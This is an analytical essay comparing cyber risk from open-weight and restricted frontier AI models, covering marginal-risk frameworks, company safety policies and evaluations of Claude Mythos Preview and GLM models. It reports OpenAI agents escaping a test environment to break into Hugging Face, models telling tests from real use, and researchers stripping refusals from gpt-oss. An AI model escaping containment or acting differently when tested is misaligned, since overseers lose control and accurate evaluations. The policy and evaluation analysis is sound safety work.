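# Open-weight models and restricted frontier models: which poses the greater cyber risk, and how to compare them

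## The two kinds of model and the argument for comparing them

Large language models can now find security flaws in software, write code that exploits them and carry out parts of an attack on a computer network. Some developers keep their most capable model on their own computers and let only chosen customers use it. Others publish the model itself, so that anyone can copy it, change it and run it with nobody watching. The published models have so far been weaker. It is hard to say which kind adds more to the risk of cyberattack, because a strong model that few people can use is dangerous for different reasons than a weaker one that anyone can use.

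Two releases in 2026 show the contrast. In April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to a small group of large technology companies, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). On June 13 the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.2, free for anyone to download. The day before, the US Commerce Department had forced two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline over cyber risk. *Model Panic*, a commentary from the R Street Institute think tank, puts the outage at 18 days. No one could have forced GLM-5.2 offline in the same way, because users could keep their own copies. Officials were still debating how Anthropic should release its models, amid what *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026)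 described as industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk.

### What a developer can still do after release

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but De Gregorio (2025) distinguishes the two terms in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, because open source, strictly defined, also requires the developer to publish the training data and code, which most developers don't do. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only the weights to run the model.

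Any customer can use a public closed model, but only through the developer's own service, where the developer can apply safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters, monitoring and account bans. A restricted model also stays on the developer's computers, but only selected users, or no one outside the company, can access it. These labels describe how a model is released more than the model itself. For example, Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to selected organisations.

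| After release, can the developer… | Restricted model | Public closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| monitor use? | Yes, over a small group of users | Yes, though it sees little of what users do with the output | No, once people run the model on their own hardware |
| update the safeguards? | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, for everyone at once | Only in a new version, which users can ignore |
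| ban a user? | Yes | Yes, though the person may open another account | No |
| withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row matters most because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. That carries some weight because Z.ai, which releases open-weight models, co-wrote the framework. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also draws a line between closed and open models in its scale of access levels, with developers keeping a degree of operational control on the closed side.

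The CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives an example of that control. Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen what they were doing.

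### Flaws, exploits and the stages of an attack

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, compares an exploit to a crowbar.

It matters a great deal whether defenders know about a flaw. An unknown flaw (a "zero-day", once attackers use it) has no repair yet, so even a careful defender is exposed. A published flaw usually has a repair, called a patch, but the owner of every affected machine still has to install it, and attackers can learn from the publication where to look. IAPS cites a survey on industrial control systems in which only 15% of organisations patched monthly or more often. It also cites a data series in which the average time from publication to confirmed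 exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. If the series groups flaws by year of publication, part of that fall may be an artefact, because a flaw published last month cannot yet have taken two years to exploit. Still, a model can clearly be useful to an attacker without discovering anything new, because plenty of old flaws remain on unpatched machines.

An exploit is only one part of an attack. An attacker typically looks for exposed systems, gains a first foothold in the network (initial access), obtains higher privileges, moves from machine to machine, and then steals or destroys something. Initial access may not need an exploit, since a stolen password or a convincing email is often enough. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI used an open-weight model to build a web page that could take files from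 the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to bring victims to the page.

To test whether a model can carry out all the stages of an attack in sequence, evaluators use a cyber range, which is a simulated network. One range at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 20 machines, a 32-step attack path and no active defenders. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's article *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

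### Capability and risk

Such tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do regardless of who uses it in practice. Risk is the expected harm, and capability is only one factor in it. Tse and colleagues analyse risk along four dimensions: the model's enabling capability, the source of the threat, the environment in which people deploy the model, and the resilience of the society around it. For cyberattacks, this means the risk depends on who can get the model, which of them want to attack, how much it costs to run, what the safeguards stop, how good the target's defences are, and how much the victim loses if those defences fail.

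Any of these, including cost, can outweigh a gap in capability. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe estimates that an attacker could run GLM-5.2 on eight Nvidia H200 chips in a warehouse somewhere. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert guesses that a model of the size he supposes Mythos to be would need about a hundred slightly older H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He warns readers not to take his figures as ground truth. But even if they are off by a factor of three, far fewer criminals could afford to run the larger model, if they could download it at all.

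The skill an attacker needs, however, is a reason to worry more about the frontier model. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that smaller models may achieve results comparable to those of Mythos, but only for people with more technical skill and better tools, while Mythos might let less skilled people mount sophisticated attacks. Greater capability therefore increases the number of people who could do damage with a model, and open release increases the number who can obtain it, but neither is enough to determine how many attacks will occur.

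The loss per attack varies just as widely. A cyberattack can defraud one person or shut down a hospital. A single flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, put millions of systems at risk in 2021.

### The argument

The case for looking at both kinds of model together, instead of judging the restricted one by itself, runs as follows:

1. A model adds to the harm from cyberattacks only if attackers can use it. Capability without access is not enough.
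2. Restriction cuts attackers' access, and it leaves the developer able to watch and remove the users it has let in.
3. Open release gives attackers access and ends the developer's control for good.
4. Some open-weight models are capable enough to help attackers in ways that earlier tools did not.
5. Therefore an assessment of the restricted model alone omits a large part of the risk.

People who make this argument often leave premise 4 unsaid, though the argument depends on it most. A published model that could barely write a working script would satisfy every other premise and add nothing to the risk. The definition of an open-weight model covers who can get it and what its developer can do afterwards, but only tests can show how good it is at hacking. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, was therefore too quick to say that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition",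 as quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on tests of hacking ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven.

Premise 1 holds for misuse, where a person sets out to attack, but not for accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker had access to the agents. Keeping a model inside the company does not prevent this kind of harm, because the company itself is running the model.

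Restriction probably does cut attackers' access, as premise 2 says, but it cuts defenders' access too. Some of the security experts and developers in Nolan's report think the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos to find and patch flaws. The premise also leaves out public closed models, which attackers can use as long as nobody stops them. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker, not an especially skilled one, who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two such models. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten violations of usage policy. A comparison of only restricted and open models would leave out attacks like his.

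The claim that open release permanently ends control is the hardest to dispute. De Gregorio lists rate limits, access controls, watermarks and monitoring among the measures that users bypass once they run a model independently, and AISI describes "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It is less certain how many attackers can benefit. Tse and colleagues think the largest open-weight models require so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. They also see a benefit for defenders, who can inspect, adapt and run the same models on their own infrastructure.

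Even if all the premises hold, the argument only gives a reason to compare the two kinds of model. It does not establish which poses the greater risk, because the omitted part of the risk could be large and still be less than half of the total.

### Who has made it

De Gregorio made the point about lost control in May 2025. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, made nearly the whole argument two months before Mythos. It responds to an essay of almost 20,000 words on the dangers of AI by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which never mentions open models. The post argues that Amodei's proposed defences fail against such models because users can strip out the guardrails, nobody can monitor use, and bad actors have access by default. Its main examples are biological weapons, surveillance and loss of control, but the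 reasoning also applies to hacking.

The post also responds to the objection its author found most common, that closed models will be so far ahead when it matters that their owners can neutralise any threat from open ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had defended a version of this. The post answers that such protection would require worldwide surveillance, which nobody has built and few would want. The objection seems somewhat stronger for cyberattacks, because defenders with a better model can patch their own software without surveillance, although they have to finish before open models catch up.

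Saxe made the argument most sharply, soon after the release of GLM-5.2. He said that providers of closed models logged everything attackers did with them, so discovery would expose the attackers' methods and targets. An open-weight model of nearly the same quality removes that worry. This is plausible, but it is unclear how much the worry had held attackers back. Saxe says only that the risk of exposure "seems" to have limited them, and the hacker in Uren's account, who edited his own résumé on the server he was attacking from, was evidently not worried about logs.

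### Three questions that people confuse

To judge which models add more harm today, one compares the world as it is with a world without the model in question.

*How much harm does restriction prevent?* Answering this requires comparing the restricted release with a world in which the developer had made the same model available to everyone.

The marginal risk of the next open release is the risk it would add to what people could already do without it. The baseline has to include every model that attackers have already downloaded.

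The answers can differ. Suppose that Mythos has caused almost no harm. This could be because the model is overrated or because restricting it works, so the lack of harm does not show that restriction is pointless. Saxe comes close to making this mistake when he argues that withholding Mythos is foolish because GLM-5.2 is dangerous, although he also makes a separate argument about what defenders lose.

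Lambert's argument has a related difficulty. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos become an open-weight model in April. His evidence was GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, which he judged to have crossed the same capability threshold and which had been out for over a month with little visible upheaval. But by the time GLM-5.3 arrived, companies with access to Mythos had had months to look for flaws and fix them. An open-weight release in April would have given attackers the model before that work was done. The inference holds only if those months made little difference. On October 30, after a wave of critical flaws came to light, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it.

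Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. People had already downloaded GLM-5.2, so the delay could affect only what the newer model added.

Much of the disagreement over policy comes from people starting with different questions. Those who look at today's harm tend to favour stronger defences. Saxe wants defenders to get the best closed models quickly, even if some attackers get them too. Uren thinks keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle and would instead tighten security across government and business. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that controls on access may draw money and attention away from that work.

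The R Street Institute doubts that restriction prevents much. It argues that restricting a model controls only that model, while the capability spreads by other routes. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) takes no position on the release decision but says it is too big for one company to make alone. It calls for independent audits and shared performance data.

Interconnects argues that general alarm about the next open release is overdone and that any fears should be tied to specific, measured skills. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when a less burdensome remedy isn't available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that a rigorous risk assessment determine how open each release may be. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models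 should set more conservative warning levels because controls added later can't make up for a mistake.

Some participants also have money at stake. In July 2026, Lawfare relayed a claim by an unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. That same month, more than 70 companies signed a letter opposing a ban, including Nvidia, which sells the chips people need to run such models.

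## The marginal-risk test and the company rules that use it

Several early warnings about open-weight models showed that a model could help with something harmful, but did not compare that help with what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists, and set out six steps for estimating it. For example, an open-weight model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models, though they stated that the views were their own.

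### The six steps

The method comes from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how.

1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different resources and will use a model differently.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open-weight models.
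3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical, like spam filters, or legal.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, since defenders can adapt and may be able to use the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will take them up.

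Phishing emails show why the defences matter. A model may write a convincing email more cheaply than a person can, but if a filter blocks such emails whether a person or a model wrote them, the model adds little harm.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The study on cyberattacks, by Seger and colleagues (2023), described the creation of malware in broad terms and named no particular kind of attacker. It didn't discuss how common such attacks already were, or compare open models with closed ones or with information on the internet. An incomplete analysis doesn't show by itself that open models have increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues point out that it isn't necessarily wrong.

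The marginal-risk test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a release is dangerous. That burden is harder to accept when the developer can't undo a mistake. In the first weeks after an open release, there will be little evidence of misuse whether the model is harmless or attackers haven't started using it yet.

### Their cybersecurity example, and what has changed

The paper illustrates the method with one threat, the automated search for software flaws. It treats writing malware as a separate threat that needs its own analysis.

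Attackers already had tools for finding flaws. Fuzzers feed a program a lot of unusual input until something breaks, and Metasploit is a free kit for testing whether a system can be broken into. They also had a built-in advantage, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders could run the same tools on their own software, protect it in layers so that one flaw was not enough, and pay outsiders to report flaws.

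The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. It was also unclear whether closed models were much safer, because security teams routinely look for flaws too, and a developer that monitors its service can't easily tell them from attackers. The authors also gave code containing a recently reported flaw to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and both found the flaw.

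They also expected defenders to benefit, because researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The method does not always favour open release. In the same paper, they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce.

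Much of the paper's cybersecurity example is out of date. In 2024 the paper could illustrate the threat with a model that spotted a mistake in a few lines of code. After Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, one can no longer argue that the added risk is low because open-weight models aren't good enough.

Existing defences also look weaker, at least for published flaws, because the IAPS data suggest that attackers now exploit such flaws faster than organisations that patch monthly can fix them.

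The low estimate depended most on the stated assumption that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools. It also depended on the assumptions that defenders would invest in using those tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic tried to make the assumption about access true for a while by giving Mythos only to selected companies, and for those companies it was true. A hospital or small firm outside the programme may have to defend itself with the same open-weight models that its attackers use.

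The authors' doubts about monitoring have held up better, given how rarely the two closed models flagged the hacker in Uren's account.

Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete rule for release decisions. It has no step for weighing the benefits of openness against the added risk, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still lack the systematic comparison with existing tools that the framework calls for.

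### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI attempted this comparison before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model in two sizes, in August 2025. Developers had often reported how frequently their models refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are little help in predicting what an attacker could do after altering a model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could and tested the result, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

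They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they removed the model's refusals with little loss of capability and trained it further in biology and hacking.

For hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges, which are security competition exercises in which the solver exploits a deliberate weakness to find hidden text. They trained the model on 264 challenges and kept a professional-level set for the final test. They also tested it on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that almost never refused these tasks.

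The extra training improved the score on the professional challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3. Every model scored zero on the cyber ranges unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures occurred because the model lost time on slow commands, used its tools poorly or abandoned working approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking itself.

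An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. But a model that fails once is likely to fail again in a similar way, so Wallace and colleagues replaced *k* with *k*^α, where α reflects how correlated the attempts are, and fitted the formula to their results. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. A well-funded group searching public code on its own machines could perhaps make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

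On hacking, the argument for release was that gpt-oss fell below "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety rules require strong safeguards. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and gpt-oss was no better at hacking than o3 even after the extra training. The researchers wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release the model, though the paper was not the final risk determination.

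This is a reasonable argument, but it is mostly about absolute risk. For biology, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For hacking, they compared it only with o3. They therefore had grounds to say that gpt-oss stayed below a limit, but they did not measure how much it added to the hacking ability already available from open-weight models.

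There are other reasons for caution. If every model scores zero on a cyber range, the results can't show which model is better. The training data included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers acknowledged that more elaborate tools might have drawn out more capability. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. On the other hand, in the biology comparison they gave gpt-oss help that they didn't give the open-weight models, which would tend to exaggerate what gpt-oss added.

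Their conclusion also applied only to the models of the time. The researchers wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level. In August 2025, OpenAI considered its most capable released models well below High. A year later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking, the level above High. Showing that a new open-weight model was no better than o3 would still be reassuring in late 2026, but a leading open-weight model would be unlikely to pass that test.

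### The baseline problem

A low estimate of marginal risk may reflect the choice of baseline rather than the model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an earlier policy brief that named two possible baselines, closed models and pre-existing technologies. Comparing an open model with an equally capable closed one isolates the effect of openness, while a comparison with older tools also counts the effect of the new capability.

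The choice matters when a closed model is already strong. An equally strong open model can still add risk, because the closed model's safeguards may work and its developer can ban attackers. Kapoor and colleagues are right that one shouldn't simply assume the safeguards work, but a developer who dismissed the added risk because attackers could get round them would be assuming that they fail. Tse and colleagues put the condition better when they say the added risk is minimal if the open model replicates capabilities that are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere". Mythos was not accessible to most attackers, so its existence could not make the marginal risk of an equally capable open-weight model small.

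A harder problem appears when developers repeat the comparison for each new release. Suppose a rule permits any open release that can complete at most five more attacks, out of a test set of 100, than the best open model before it. If the best existing model completes ten, and each new release completes four more than the last, every release passes even though the number of completed attacks keeps rising. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

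| Release | Attacks completed, out of 100 | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | – | – |
| First | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Fifth | 30 | 4 | 20 |
| Tenth | 50 | 4 | 40 |

Every release passes, and after ten of them attackers have a model that completes five times as many attacks. In general, if each release may add as much as *e*, *n* releases may add as much as *n* × *e*, and the rule sets no limit on *n*. No single assessment would record the large increase, because each one measures only the change since the last.

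Wallace and colleagues recognized this danger in their own approach. They warned that a series of open releases could gradually raise capabilities to High or Critical levels without any single release being a clear jump, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Marginal risk also depends on the order of releases. If two companies have equally capable models, both stronger than anything attackers can download, the first to publish adds the whole increase in risk and the second adds almost nothing. When each expects the other to publish anyway, both can argue that their own release makes no difference. If both act on that argument, attackers get the capability.

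One reply is to fix the date of the baseline, so that small increases in risk are added together. Developers already do this for some other risks. Anthropic's safety policy includes a test of whether a model can replace rare weapons specialists, and its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI compares what its researchers can do with a model's help to what they could do in 2024.

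But a fixed baseline gradually goes out of date. Defenders also have better tools than they had in 2023, and nobody can observe what 2026 would have been like without the models released in between. Eventually every new model will look dangerous compared with 2023, even one that adds nothing to what attackers downloaded last month. A fixed baseline is useful for measuring how far risk has risen, but it can't show whether withholding the next model would help.

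A cap on total risk deals with the accumulation more directly, because once the total reaches the cap, developers have to stop releasing models or defences have to improve. But somebody has to decide which developers stop. The developer whose model would cross the cap may be adding less risk than several developers before it, and holding its model back achieves little if equally capable models are already available. One company can't enforce a cap on the others. Setting one could still be worthwhile, because if the industry had already exceeded it, governments would at least know that they need to strengthen defences.

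Tse and colleagues suggest a third remedy, which is to set explicit triggers for re-evaluating a model after its release. They argue that a single comparison on the day of release isn't enough, because people may train an open-weight model further and weaken its safeguards. Testing before release has also become less reliable, since frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Re-evaluation would catch some of these problems, but it would solve the baseline problem only if the evaluators also kept an earlier point of comparison.

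The same paper recommends the most intensive checks for open-weight releases that exceed the closed frontier. That is sensible, but if open models always trail the closed frontier by a few months, none will ever meet this condition, however dangerous the frontier becomes. The more conservative warning levels that the paper recommends elsewhere would then have to trigger the checks.

For now, the most useful practice would be for developers to publish two comparisons with each release, one with the best model attackers can already obtain and one with the best model they could obtain on a fixed earlier date. A developer could then argue that its own release adds little risk while still showing how much a series of releases has added.

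### What companies may conclude from a rival's release

The baseline problem also arises in companies' own safety rules. If a rival publishes a dangerous open-weight model, a company can treat that model as a fixed part of the baseline and relax its own precautions. How easily it can do so depends on the wording of its rules.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model with High capability before deploying it. A model with Critical capability also requires safeguards during development. But when OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision.

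OpenAI attached four conditions to any such adjustment. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

An open-weight model with High hacking capability would be an obvious case for using this clause. OpenAI could conclude, perhaps correctly, that some safeguard on its own service now prevents little harm because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the condition about overall risk is a marginal-risk test, so it allows a series of adjustments that each add little risk. The promise to remain more protective also requires very little of OpenAI when the rival's model has no lasting safeguards. The public acknowledgement may be the most valuable condition,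 because it would let outsiders count the adjustments.

The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the breach of Hugging Face and the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

#### Meta and the EU code

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in 2025, reserves its most serious category for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. Read literally, this excludes Meta's model if attackers can already cause the outcome with a rival's openly released model. The test rightly avoids treating a model as exceptional for enabling something that anyone can already do. But it also means that two equally dangerous models can each keep the other out of the category, and it gives a developer a reason to let a rival release first.

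The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess risks including cyberattacks and to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before putting it on the market. A signatory may do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. However, the reference model's own risks must be acceptable, so a rival's dangerous open release would not qualify.

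#### Anthropic

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that commitment. Version 3.4 (July 8, 2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

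The change may be smaller than it looks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the new version, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic noted that the company's earlier policies also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

The current policy defines a marginal-risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Because the risks must be unavoidable, rivals' open-weight models give Anthropic a stronger basis for this argument than their closed models do. A rival could still reduce the risk from a closed model, but not from an open-weight one that people have already downloaded.

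The company may find that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, but justify going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. It must then publish, apart from redactions, how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

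Anthropic also commits to saying when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the model adds little to the total. Of these company rules, this one best addresses the baseline problem, because readers can follow total risk as well as the latest increase. But it covers disclosure and approval, and does not set a level of total risk at which Anthropic has to stop.

The policy is also less clear on hacking than on some other dangers. Its table of capability thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and the automation of research. It has no row for cyberattacks, so it sets no threshold for hacking ability. The general rules on risk reports can still cover a cyber threat if Anthropic itself judges the threat to be catastrophic.

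Other promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automating AI research, so hacking ability alone triggers neither promise.

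An open release could weaken both promises. A rival that published a highly capable open-weight model would end the lead that the promise to delay depends on. If that rival could not make a strong case that it had contained the risk, the condition that all competitors have strong measures would also fail, even if every other company had them.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company wouldn't follow in practice. But it warns that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. If they did, each company's weaker rules could help justify the next company's decision to relax its own, repeating the baseline problem with safeguards instead of capabilities.

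These rules don't require a company to relax its safeguards. Under its policy, Anthropic may pause in situations its specific promises don't cover. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. GLM-5.3 was already free to download on that date.

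## Claude Mythos Preview: the risk that remains when access is restricted

Anthropic's pause in November 2026 covered all its new advanced models, whereas in April it had withheld only Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Events in the months after April give some idea of how much risk restriction removes and how much remains.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Mythos Preview on April 7. According to the company, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching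 it.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was concerned about more than Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws, and most concerned about its ability to turn them into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Mozilla had already patched these flaws, and the exploits attacked only that component, so the result doesn't mean the model broke into an up-to-date browser 181 times. But it is a very large improvement for two months.

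Carlini and colleagues also say that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. Cost was not much of an obstacle either, since about a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. However, the model found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines but could not produce a working exploit for it.

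Anthropic did not specifically train the model to hack. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so any developer that builds a good enough coding model may give it similar hacking ability without intending to.

Outsiders could check little of this in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published digital fingerprints of some of its reports, so that people could later confirm it had already written them.

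By June, outsiders had enough public evidence to review the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was a big advance in finding flaws, because Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found a single low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

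### Who received the model, and on what terms

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source software.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). IAPS estimates that this made the model about five times as expensive to run as Opus 4.6. Anthropic also promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

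Anthropic gave two reasons for not releasing Claude Mythos Preview generally. It did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it wanted defenders to start repairing important systems before similar models became widely available.

Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, June 2, 2026). On October 6, the company moved Glasswing members into a larger programme with three levels of access that qualifying security professionals could apply to join.

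### What the UK's tests showed

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

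The AI Security Institute then received a newer version of the model. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model had previously finished "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

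Ten attempts is a small sample, so a rise from three successes to six could be luck. But the "Cooling Tower" result also suggests an improvement, and Epoch AI found the newer version much stronger at developing exploits. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing participants received this newer version, so the institute's first results understated the capabilities they had access to. A developer can improve a restricted model without any public release, and outside estimates of the risk may then be out of date without outsiders knowing.

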